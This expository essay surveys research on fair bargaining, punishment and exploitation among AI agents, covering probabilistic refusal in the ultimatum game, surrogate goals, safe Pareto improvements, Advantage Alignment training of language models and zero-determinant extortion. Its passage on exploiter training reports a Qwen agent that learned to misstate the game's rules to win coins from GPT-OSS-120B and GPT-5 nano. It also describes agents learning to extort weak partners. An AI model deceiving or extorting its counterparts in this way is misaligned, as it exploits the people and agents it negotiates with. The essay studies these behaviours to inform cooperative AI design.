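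Suppose B thinks the fair result is 11 for A and 13 for B. If A agrees, other agents will have a reason to adopt whatever idea of fairness suits them. If A refuses outright, both get only 8. Yudkowsky proposes that A instead settle for something like 10 for itself and 11 for B. Both do better than 8, but B gets less than the 12 it would have had from the deal A considers fair, so it gains nothing by demanding more. In general, an agent following this proposal accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under the fair one.

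In the ultimatum game there is no such intermediate deal to pick, but the responder can create one by refusing at random. A proposer who offers q dollars keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p(10 − q), which is no more than the fair $5 as long as

p ≤ 5/(10 − q).

The responder should therefore accept an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. Yudkowsky's 2016 version raises 5/(10 − q), where q is the offer in dollars, to the power 1.01. This puts the acceptance rate just below the limit, so the proposer's expected payoff falls slightly as its offers get worse.

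The table shows what each side loses at the limit, compared with certain acceptance. The last column applies the human acceptance rates above.

| Offer | Highest safe acceptance rate | Proposer's expected loss | Responder's expected loss | Proposer's expected loss against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $1.00 | $0.67 | $1.26 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.00 | $0.86 | $3.85 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $3.00 | $0.75 | $5.84 |
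| $1 | 56% | $4.00 | $0.44 | $7.20 |

Under the rule, the proposer loses exactly what it asked for beyond $5, much like a defector facing generous tit-for-tat at its limit.

People accept offers of $3 or less out of $10 about 45% of the time. Yudkowsky's rule would accept a $3 offer 71% of the time, so people reject it nearly twice as often as the rule does. He calls the human pattern "more vengeful" but gives a reason it could be useful, which is that a proposer usually doesn't know which responder it will face, and some responders are pushovers. Suppose one responder in five accepts anything. The other four must then lower their acceptance rate from 71% to 64% to keep a $3 offer less profitable for the proposer than an even split. As with missed defections in the prisoner's dilemma, a harsher response can be necessary when exploitation often goes unanswered. However, one in five is a lot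 of pushovers, and even then the acceptance rate falls only seven points, leaving it well above the human rate of 45%.

### Refusal compared with revenge

A responder could also accept the $4 and take revenge afterwards. Suppose that, as in the study by Crockett and colleagues, each dollar it spends on punishment takes $2 from the other side.

| Response to an offer of $4 | Responder expects | Proposer expects | Lost from the $10 |
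|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $4.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| Accept with probability 5/6 | $3.33 | $5.00 | $1.67 |
| Accept, then spend $0.50 on a penalty | $3.50 | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Accept, then spend $3 on a penalty | $1.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $10.00 |

A small penalty after the deal sacrifices slightly less value than refusing at random, so a response isn't excessive just because it comes after the deal. The advantage of refusal is that it can't leave the proposer worse off than its disagreement point, which is where the proposer would have been without the responder. A penalty can leave the proposer much worse off than that, and it also requires the responder to have some means of hurting the people it deals with.

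Both methods depend on following through. An agent using the probabilistic rule has to turn down a $4 offer one time in six and get nothing, which makes sense only if its policy affects the offers it receives. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its writer's attempt to do this at work. Before a performance review, the writer, who ran a risk analytics team, told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, but would stay with only 90% probability after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. They got the average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this would cause a lasting loss of trust.

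### Testing the rule

Small, honest disagreements about fairness rarely prevent a deal. If the proposer wants d dollars more than the responder thinks fair, the deal fails with probability d/(5 + d), which is about 0.2% for a one-cent disagreement and 17% for a one-dollar disagreement. The responder doesn't need to know whether the proposer is sincere, a big advantage over the agents in Mahadew and Shock's experiments, which had to infer their partner's intentions. Sincere and greedy proposers face the same odds, and neither expects to profit from asking for more.

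The rule doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes that both agents have some definition of fairness, and notes that there is no standard unit for comparing how much each agent values an outcome. If a responder decides that its fair share is $9, under the same formula it accepts an even split only one time in five. The responder is then extorting the proposer by following a rule meant to resist exploitation. The proposer can defend itself by applying the rule too, offering $9 with a probability below 5/9 so that the responder expects less than $5.

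The responder also has to know how much there is to divide. If it thinks the total is $10 when it is really $12, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $8. If the responder accepts such offers 5/6 of the time, the proposer gets $6.67 on average, more than the $6 it would get from an even split, so it gains by making the unfair offer. Outside the laboratory, bargainers commonly hide how much a deal is worth.

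Repeated offers are a more serious problem. In the discussion under Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), one commenter imagines a proposer who asks for a 9–1 split of $10 and, if refused, offers 5–5. If the responder accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer averages $7. At any acceptance rate a above zero, the proposer averages 9a + 5(1 − a) = 5 + 4a dollars, which is more than the $5 from an even split.

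The responder should therefore refuse the opening offer every time. It loses nothing by doing so if a fair offer will follow, but it is hard to know when an offer is final. The other side sometimes makes a better offer because it has learned something new, and a responder that refuses on principle to reopen talks will miss good deals. Another commenter couldn't find a rule that allows for this without making the responder exploitable.

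### How much a demand should cost

Probabilistic refusal destroys value, so one question is whether the proposer must lose anything by making an unfair demand. In reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round example, A would get 11 instead of 10 and B would get 12 instead of 11, so both would prefer this outcome.

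But then B gets 12 whether or not it insists on its own idea of fairness, so it can reduce A's payoff without reducing its own. One commenter pointed out that this exposes A to "petty sadists", agents that put a small negative value on what others receive. Yudkowsky's penalty deters them if it is large enough.

Under his 2016 formula, a proposer that offers $4 instead of $5 loses less than a cent on average, while the responder loses $1.67. A proposer that values the responder's loss of a dollar at more than about half a cent would therefore make the low offer. The responder can deter much more spiteful proposers by accepting $4 no more than 80% of the time instead of 83%. The low offer is then unattractive even to a proposer that would pay ten cents to make the responder lose a dollar.

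A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* notes that whoever commits first has the advantage, because a proposer can say it fixed its offer before hearing about the responder's policy. Samin's answer is to respond to the offer itself and ignore how it came about, so that committing early gains nothing. This works only if the agent can recognise that somebody made the offer to influence it. An agent should still yield to hazards that nobody controls, as a driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, so an exploiter has a reason to disguise its offer as such a hazard. One commenter compares this to companies that give their customer service staff no authority to discuss terms.

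The policy also faces a symmetry problem. If a target benefits from ignoring the other side's commitments, so does the party making the threat. The target may have good reason to refuse in order to discourage threats, and the threatener may have good reason to carry them out in order to discourage refusals. Samin's commenter doubts that clever reasoning alone will favour the target and says this problem motivates much of the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

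### When fair agents punish each other

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when two learning agents each follow a reasonable idea of fairness, but not the same one. Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Second player picks Bach | Second player picks Stravinsky |
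|---|---|---|
| First player picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the largest total will choose Bach, and an agent that cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky. Tossing a coin between the two maximises the product of the players' payoffs, which is another well-known standard of fairness. If the players follow different standards, they can easily end up with nothing, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

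Stastny and colleagues also built a grid game with coins. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them benefits from it more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff. A more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

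The experiments used two kinds of agent. One used LOLA, a learning method that takes account of how the other player learns. The other used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which extends tit-for-tat to games with many moves. This second agent trains one policy for cooperating, which maximises some measure of both players' welfare, and another for punishing. When it detects that its partner has departed from the cooperative policy, it temporarily switches to the punishing one.

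Agents that had trained separately generally managed to cooperate in the usual social dilemmas, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. They often failed in games with competing ideas of fairness, and did much worse when they had learned different ideas. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents treated some of each other's fair play as defection and punished it. Cooperation was scored on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the best result by any of the standards in use. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, while pairing one such agent with an inequality-averse agent produced a score of 0.12.

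The design of the punishment made this worse. The original algorithm punished by playing selfishly, but Stastny and colleagues replaced this with a policy that minimises the other player's reward. In the coin game, an agent can punish by waiting, so that nobody collects anything, instead of picking up its own disagreement coins. It gives up points to make its partner lose more, which goes beyond self-protection, and in these cases there was no exploitation to protect against.

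One solution was to have agents check whether a partner was following a different norm before punishing it. The modified agent has a list of acceptable welfare measures. If its partner's behaviour fits another measure on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. Coordination in the game Bach or Stravinsky then failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. In the coin game, an agent that accepted only the largest total payoff scored 0.69 with a flexible partner and 0.12 with one that insisted on equality.

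But flexible agents can be exploited. Suppose the first player in Bach or Stravinsky accepts either standard while the second insists on equality. They settle on Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 when it could have had 4. The second player therefore has a reason to keep its list of acceptable standards short.

Stastny and colleagues derived a limit on how far an agent can adapt without giving either side an incentive to abandon its own norm. When two agents with different norms meet, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two norms. In Bach or Stravinsky, the limit is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. Armstrong's proposal gives the same numbers, since each player gets what the other's standard would allow it. Agents that punish immediately can do far worse. Stastny and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, two agents that each maximise a reasonable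 welfare measure can end up minimising each other's payoffs permanently.

These small agents played very simple games and knew each other's rewards exactly. Since then, language models have become the usual negotiating agents, and they can ask why an offer is low before deciding whether to refuse it.

### Language models as negotiators

Language models vary widely in how they play the ultimatum game. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) changed the stakes and told models that they were playing against either a human or an AI. Some models accepted whatever they were offered, like the textbook responder, while others turned down low offers as people do, according to BFI's research brief on the study (2026). As proposers, some offered well over half. Araujo and Uhlig found that this apparent generosity reflected the risk of refusal. If so, an agent known to refuse low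 offers can get better terms from such models without having to punish them.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. People in an international competition wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times in several scenarios. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Positive language, expressions of gratitude and questions were all associated with more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but they also tended to have longer conversations, which were more likely to end in an impasse.

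These correlations between an agent's style and its results don't show that adding warmth to a given agent would improve its deals, but they do suggest that warmth and firmness are compatible. An agent can thank the other side for an offer, ask how it arrived at the price and still say no. Looking only at completed deals can lead a developer to pick the wrong agent. An agent that wins 70% of the gains but reaches a deal only 60% of the time gets 42% overall, while one that splits the gains evenly and closes 90% of its deals gets 45%.

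### Making failed bargaining less destructive

Even with a good policy, an agent will sometimes fail to reach a deal, and the other side may then carry out any threat it has made. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. It is meant to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without changing anyone's demands.

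A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose B demands $50 from A and threatens to wipe A's customer records if A refuses. Losing the records would cost A $100, and wiping them would cost B $10. A gives in to such threats 30% of the time.

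1. A adopts a surrogate goal. It now also cares about preserving a folder of random numbers that has no other use.
2. A makes it known that it will concede to threats against the folder exactly as often as it concedes to threats against the records.
3. Deleting the folder costs B only $9, so B prefers to threaten the folder.
4. A still concedes 30% of the time. When it refuses, B deletes the folder, and the customer records survive.

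| | Threat against the records | Threat against the folder |
|---|---|---|
| B's demand | $50 | $50 |
| Chance that A concedes | 30% | 30% |
| B's expected gain | $8.00 | $8.70 |
| A's expected loss, by its original goals | $85 | $15 |

A is no easier to exploit than before, as long as the two threats cost B almost the same. If the surrogate threat is much cheaper, B may make threats it wouldn't otherwise have made. For example, if A conceded only 16% of the time, threatening the records would lose B 40 cents on average, but threatening the folder would gain it 44 cents. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) therefore suggests making the surrogate threat only very slightly cheaper, or cheaper still if B needs compensation for the risk that A won't respond to it.

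Another method changes what happens after talks break down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gives an example in which two parties send representatives to bargain over a contested resource. Each party tells its representative to make the same demands it otherwise would, but not to raise a military, and to dislike an unarmed conflict as much as it would have disliked an armed one. The representatives then bargain as they would have without these instructions, and if their demands clash, the conflict does less damage.

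DiGiovanni's agenda describes a case in which agents submit computer programs to negotiate for them. Agent A demands half of a contested prize. Agent B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each agent can keep its demand but add a clause to its program that commits it to fighting without the doomsday device if the talks fail and the other program has the same clause. They will still fight, because B hasn't lowered its demand and A hasn't given in, but both will be better off than if B had set off the device.

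### Would agents agree to this?

Someone may still prefer to reject a bargain that leaves everyone better off. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page discusses three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to use.

If failed bargaining does less harm, each side can risk demanding more, and bargaining may then fail more often. Insurance has a similar problem. DiGiovanni replies that an agent should take part only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made if the agent had stayed out, a condition he calls participation independence.

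It may not be enough for an agent's demand to stay the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. An agent might demand 60% in both cases, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't take part. The expectation of less damaging conflict has still raised its demand. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear which of the two conditions agents would insist on.

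An agent may turn down a chance to make conflict less destructive in order to signal that it doesn't fear conflict, since the other side may then concede more. An agent that does take part may worry that those who refuse will see it as soft and bargain harder. DiGiovanni proposes offering the less destructive outcome only to agents that don't bargain harder against participants, so an agent that raised its demands to exploit the offer would lose it. He admits that this works less well if agents respond only to crude information, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

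The remaining obstacle is that the agents may want different improvements and fight over those, which recreates the original problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a partial solution for agents that can read each other's programs. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each will be willing to renegotiate at least until it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse.

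In Bach or Stravinsky, this guarantees a payoff of 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, the same limit that Stastny and colleagues found. When two players divide $10, the guarantee gives no protection, because an efficient division can leave one of them with $0. It helps most when failing to agree would be worse than surrendering completely, as with a doomsday device.

The guarantee also doesn't reward aggression. The fallback is no better for either side than the other's full surrender would be. An agent can safely accept such a fallback only because neither side gains from causing a breakdown to reach it. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2013 principle, though the fallback here can be much worse than the fair deal.

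These results rest on the strong assumptions that each agent can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, and that neither sees the other's program before choosing its own. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied weaker forms of commitment, including promises that the other side can verify only afterwards. They found efficient ways to search for safe Pareto improvements in some cases and showed that in others even deciding whether one exists is computationally hard.

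DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own goals without human approval. This is a sensible safety measure, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available. Or two systems might each commit to demanding 60% of something before seeing that the other had done the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments like these without considering alternatives. Attendees at a workshop it held in February 2026 stressed the need for such tests, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

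Spite is a different kind of obstacle. In the customer records example, carrying out the threat against the records costs B $1 more than deleting the folder, and it costs A $100 more. If B values each dollar that A loses at more than one cent, it will go back to threatening the records. A could persuade B to threaten the folder instead by making it even cheaper to delete, but that would also make B more tempted to threaten A in the first place.

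## Training agents that cannot be exploited

Developers rarely write an agent's strategy by hand and mostly use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought a high reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this tends to produce two agents that always defect. At the start, neither agent's cooperation depends on what the other does, so each gets more by defecting. Once both have learned to defect, neither receives any cooperation that it could lose by defecting again.

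Training methods that avoid this outcome have to teach an agent to respond to defection. Researchers have judged these methods mainly by how many points the agents earn, so readers who want to know how harshly the agents punish have to look at the training rules, the payoffs and a few sample games.

### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its actions change what the other agent learns or does. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with LOLA, one of the two methods that Stastny and colleagues used. An ordinary learner updates its parameters θ₁ to raise V(θ₁, θ₂), its expected payoff given its partner's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent updates θ₁ to raise V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on how the agent plays, because a partner learns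 to defect less if it loses points by defecting. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, even when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

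Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to one extra term in the training signal. The term uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a round is how much better off it is, counting expected future payoffs, than it expected to be before the round. Let Aₜ and Bₜ be the advantages of agents A and B in round t. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes A's move more likely if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

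Aₜ + βδHₜBₜ, where Hₜ = δAₜ₋₁ + δ²Aₜ₋₂ + …

Here Hₜ sums up how well A has done so far, with recent rounds counting for more. Bₜ is how well the current round turns out for B, δ is the discount factor, and β sets the weight of the new term. The term's effect depends on the signs of Hₜ and Bₜ:

| | A's move is good for B | A's move is bad for B |
|---|---|---|
| A has done well so far | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
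| A has done badly so far | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

After bad experiences, the term therefore favours moves that hurt B. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.9, and B cheated A in the last round, so that A's advantage was −2. Hₜ is then −1.8, and a move that lowers B's prospects by one point adds 0.9 × (−1.8) × (−1), or about 1.6, to the training signal. Training will favour this move even if A loses up to 1.6 points by making it.

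Duque and colleagues derived the term from A's own expected payoff, assuming that B will do less of whatever lowers B's payoff. The harm is therefore deterrent punishment, a means of changing B's conduct. But the formula doesn't keep the punishment proportionate, because the term grows with A's loss, whereas the punishment needed to deter B depends on B's gain. Hₜ also doesn't depend on who caused the loss, so A's own mistakes and bad luck can count against B. A single bad round keeps pulling Hₜ down in later rounds, with a weight of 90%, then 81%, then 73%.

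The term also doesn't encourage forgiveness once two agents have settled into cooperation. Duque and colleagues proved that it has no effect when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a long enough game, two grim trigger players are in equilibrium, just as two tit-for-tat players are, so if training leads the agents to grim trigger, the term won't move them away from it.

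Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train small neural networks on the prisoner's dilemma, and the networks learned something close to tit-for-tat. The researchers also tested the method in a harvesting game, where seven agents eat apples from bushes and the apples stop growing back if none are left nearby. Five Advantage Alignment agents playing alongside two exploiters kept more bushes alive than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did. This is mildly reassuring about harm to bystanders, because punishing the exploiters by stripping the bushes would have hurt everyone.

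### Language models trained to resist

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it in three games of ten rounds each.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs. The instructions called the moves A and B, so that models would not recognise the game.
- In the splitting game, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. One kind of item is worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 10, and the third is worth the same to both. Each player asks for some number of each item. If they ask for more than ten between them, they share the items in proportion to their requests.
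- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages before making their requests, and both see the hands and requests afterwards.

In the last two games, the pair earns the most if each item goes to the player who values it more. Greedy players ask for everything, so when two of them play each other, they split everything equally.

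Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they held but still asked for all the coins.

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs stopped the agents from being greedy but left them easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, two of these agents playing each other earned 49.9 points each per round, when the maximum is 50. Against a greedy agent, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6.

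Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment eight times, each from a different random starting point. The table gives average points per round, with the trained agent's score first.

| Partner of the Advantage Alignment agent | Splitting game | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| An agent that always cooperates | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
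| A greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| For comparison: two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| For comparison: two perfect cooperators | 127.5 each | 50 each |

The agents cooperated fairly well with copies of themselves and lost very little to greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and lost only the first round to a constant defector. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

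The table also suggests that the trained agents took advantage of partners who never resist. Some of this comes from failed training runs, since two of the eight runs in both splitting games ended in greed. If those two runs treated cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, one can subtract them from the averages. In Trust-and-Split, the other six runs then earned about 43 points against cooperators, who earned about 44, so those runs did not exploit them. In the splitting game, the same calculation gives 131 and 114, so some exploitation remains.

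Six successes out of eight is a decent rate for this kind of training, but it may not carry over to other models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the outputs became malformed.

Without the extra term in the training signal (β at zero), agents became greedy in every run. But setting β too high can reward an agent for a mutually damaging fight. The term multiplies A's past advantages by B's current one, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so an agent can raise it by doing badly itself. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greed.

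Piche and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Qwen agent to exploit a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this. GPT-5 nano, also on low reasoning effort, accepted the same kind of false claim after about 150 training steps, though the researchers ran that test only once because of its cost.

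The exploiter failed to exploit the fixed Advantage Alignment agents. On average over eight runs, it learned to cooperate with them instead, because cooperating earned it more.

### Tit-for-tat or grim trigger?

The payoffs show that these agents resist exploitation, but not how they treat a partner who has stopped exploiting them. The best evidence on that comes from a few sample games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agent answered one defection with one defection and then cooperated again, as tit-for-tat does.

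Results from the splitting game are less clear. An early version of the paper by Piche and colleagues described a sample game as grim trigger. The partner, Bob, was greedy in round 2, and the trained agent, Alice, was greedy from round 3 until the end of the game. The current version describes its example as tit-for-tat. Alice is again greedy in rounds 3 and 4, but she returns to cooperating once Bob cooperates. The two versions may describe different games.

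Even if Alice did eventually forgive Bob, the early transcript shows more than tit-for-tat. Bob had already gone back to a fair request in round 3, yet Alice was still greedy in round 4. One can work out what this cost him from the requests and the value of the items:

| Round | Who was greedy | Alice's points | Bob's points | Effect on Alice | Effect on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob | 100 | 155 | −50 | +5 |
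| 3 | Alice | 155 | 100 | +5 | −50 |
| 4 | Alice | 110 | 55 | +5 | −50 |

The last two columns compare each result with what the players would have got if both had been fair. Bob gained 5 points and lost 100 over the next two rounds. If Alice had carried on to round 10 while he remained fair, he would have lost 400.

Greed in this game does far more damage than the greedy player gains, so a very mild response is enough to deter it. If Alice forgives nine offences out of ten, a patient Bob breaks even, compared with one in three in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat takes ten times as much from Bob as he gained, although it looks proportionate.

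One plausible reason punishment might last longer in the splitting game is that the agents had little practice at forgiving, though Piche and colleagues don't test this. Once two agents cooperate reliably, tit-for-tat and grim trigger earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. An agent learns to forgive only if it meets partners who defect and then return to cooperation. Here the agent played against itself and earlier versions of itself, some of which may have been greedy from start to finish. Against such partners, an agent does best if it never trusts anyone who has been greedy once.

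Cooperation is also harder to recognise in the splitting game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a move is a single letter. The items in the splitting game change in value every round, and an agent has to compare three requests with both players' values to see whether its partner has been fair. In round 3, Bob's request was fair but still asked for all the books, because books were worth 10 to both players, and Alice could have mistaken this for greed.

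The payoffs may also matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheated player who retaliates against a cooperator wins back 2 of the 3 points it lost. In the splitting game, it wins back only 5 of 50, so its record of past results, Hₜ, stays further below zero and the training signal continues to favour moves that hurt the partner.

The weight β was 1.0 in the splitting game and 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because β was 2.0 in Trust-and-Split, and in the sample game there Alice punished Bob in round 7 and cooperated again in round 9, after he had resumed cooperating.

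An experimenter could tell whether the trained agent behaves more like tit-for-tat or grim trigger by having a scripted partner be greedy once and fair from then on, and counting the rounds until the agent cooperated again. Piche and colleagues report no such count, and no figure for how much the agents' punishments reduced their partners' payoffs. The exploiter's failure doesn't distinguish the two strategies either, since cooperation is the best reply to both.

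### Extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's behaviour may use that ability to get more than its fair share. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model played against an ordinary learner and updated its parameters only after its partner had updated several times. According to Piche and colleagues, agents trained this way can steer their partners into outcomes that leave the partners open to exploitation.

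Extortion is a strategy that makes the other side's best reply a cooperation from which the extortioner gains more. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that this is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even for a player who remembers only the last round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, such a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. If A is the extortioner, the relationship is

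A's payoff − 1 = χ × (B's payoff − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, A gets three points above this baseline for every point B gets above it. If χ is 1, both players get the same payoff, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy can then be viewed as tit-for-tat.

Suppose χ is 3 and B always cooperates. If A cooperates in a share c of the rounds, it averages 3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c points, while B averages 3c. The relationship requires

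4 − 2c = 3(3c − 1),

which gives c = 7/11. A therefore averages 3.73 points and B 1.91. One way for A to achieve this is to cooperate with the following probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| A cooperated and B defected | 1/2 |
| A defected and B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

B would like to do better than 1.91, but no other way of playing gives it more. Constant defection would leave it with 1.

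The extortioner can't be exploited, since it never averages less than its partner. But it goes beyond firmness by defecting in four rounds out of eleven against a partner who has never defected. Extortion also fails against another extortioner, because if both players insist on a factor of 3, the only payoffs that satisfy both are 1 each.

Extortion has another weakness, which comes from the relationship between the two scores. When χ is 3, A loses three points for every point that B gives up. The more A demands, the less B has to give up to reduce A's score by a given amount.

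### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Extortion can be a step toward cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), learning-aware agents, which saw their partners learn over many games, extorted naive agents, which saw only the current game. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

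Both kinds of partner were necessary. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection, while mixed groups learned to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues used this to explain when LOLA works. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the partner it simulates still plays much like a LOLA agent, and cooperation follows. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the simulated partner behaves like a naive learner, and LOLA produces agents that extort and do badly against each other.

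Meulemans and colleagues also measured punishment in a game about a shared orchard. Apples grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents taught naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. When learning-aware agents trained with both naive partners and each other, zapping became less common and they divided the cleaning more fairly. An agent can evidently exploit a partner while reducing open conflict, so a low rate of punishment doesn't show that an agent is fair.

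Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half of their games were against another learning agent and half against a fixed player that reacted to the last round with randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps:

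1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed players. It learned to work out how its partner played and to switch to the best reply within a single game. This is in-context adaptation, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes with what it has just seen while its parameters stay the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. Its partner switched to whatever paid best, so the new agent could make an unequal kind of cooperation the best option available.
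3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, in the strategies they started with.

In the full experiment, all of this happens together, and the agents end up cooperating. In experiments that Weis and colleagues repeated ten times, removing either the pool of fixed players or the agents' uncertainty about their partner led to mutual defection. Without the fixed players, an agent had no reason to learn how to adapt. Agents that received a description of their partner at the start of a game didn't have to work it out from the partner's moves, so there was much less adaptation for other agents to shape.

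Weis and colleagues measured how much the final agents cooperate with each other, not how long they punish a partner who defects once and then stops, so the results are little evidence of how harsh the agents are. The training does give them an incentive to exploit weak partners, since the best reply to a fixed player that always cooperates is to always defect. A developer who trains a negotiating agent only against a fixed model that adapts to its partner is repeating step 2 and may well produce an extortioner.

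### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched people with computer programs that played either extortionate or generous strategies. A generous strategy also ties the two players' payoffs together, but it accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff. The extortionate programs earned more than every person they played against, but less than the generous programs did.

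People could maximise their own earnings by cooperating fully with either a generous or an extortionate program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data for the strongest versions of each. People cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% of the time with the extortionate one. Withholding cooperation from the extortionate program reduced their own earnings, and reduced the program's earnings even more.

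It is hard to say whether this was deterrent punishment or vengefulness. The programs never changed their strategies, so punishing them achieved nothing, but the participants didn't know this and may have been trying to change their partner's behavior.

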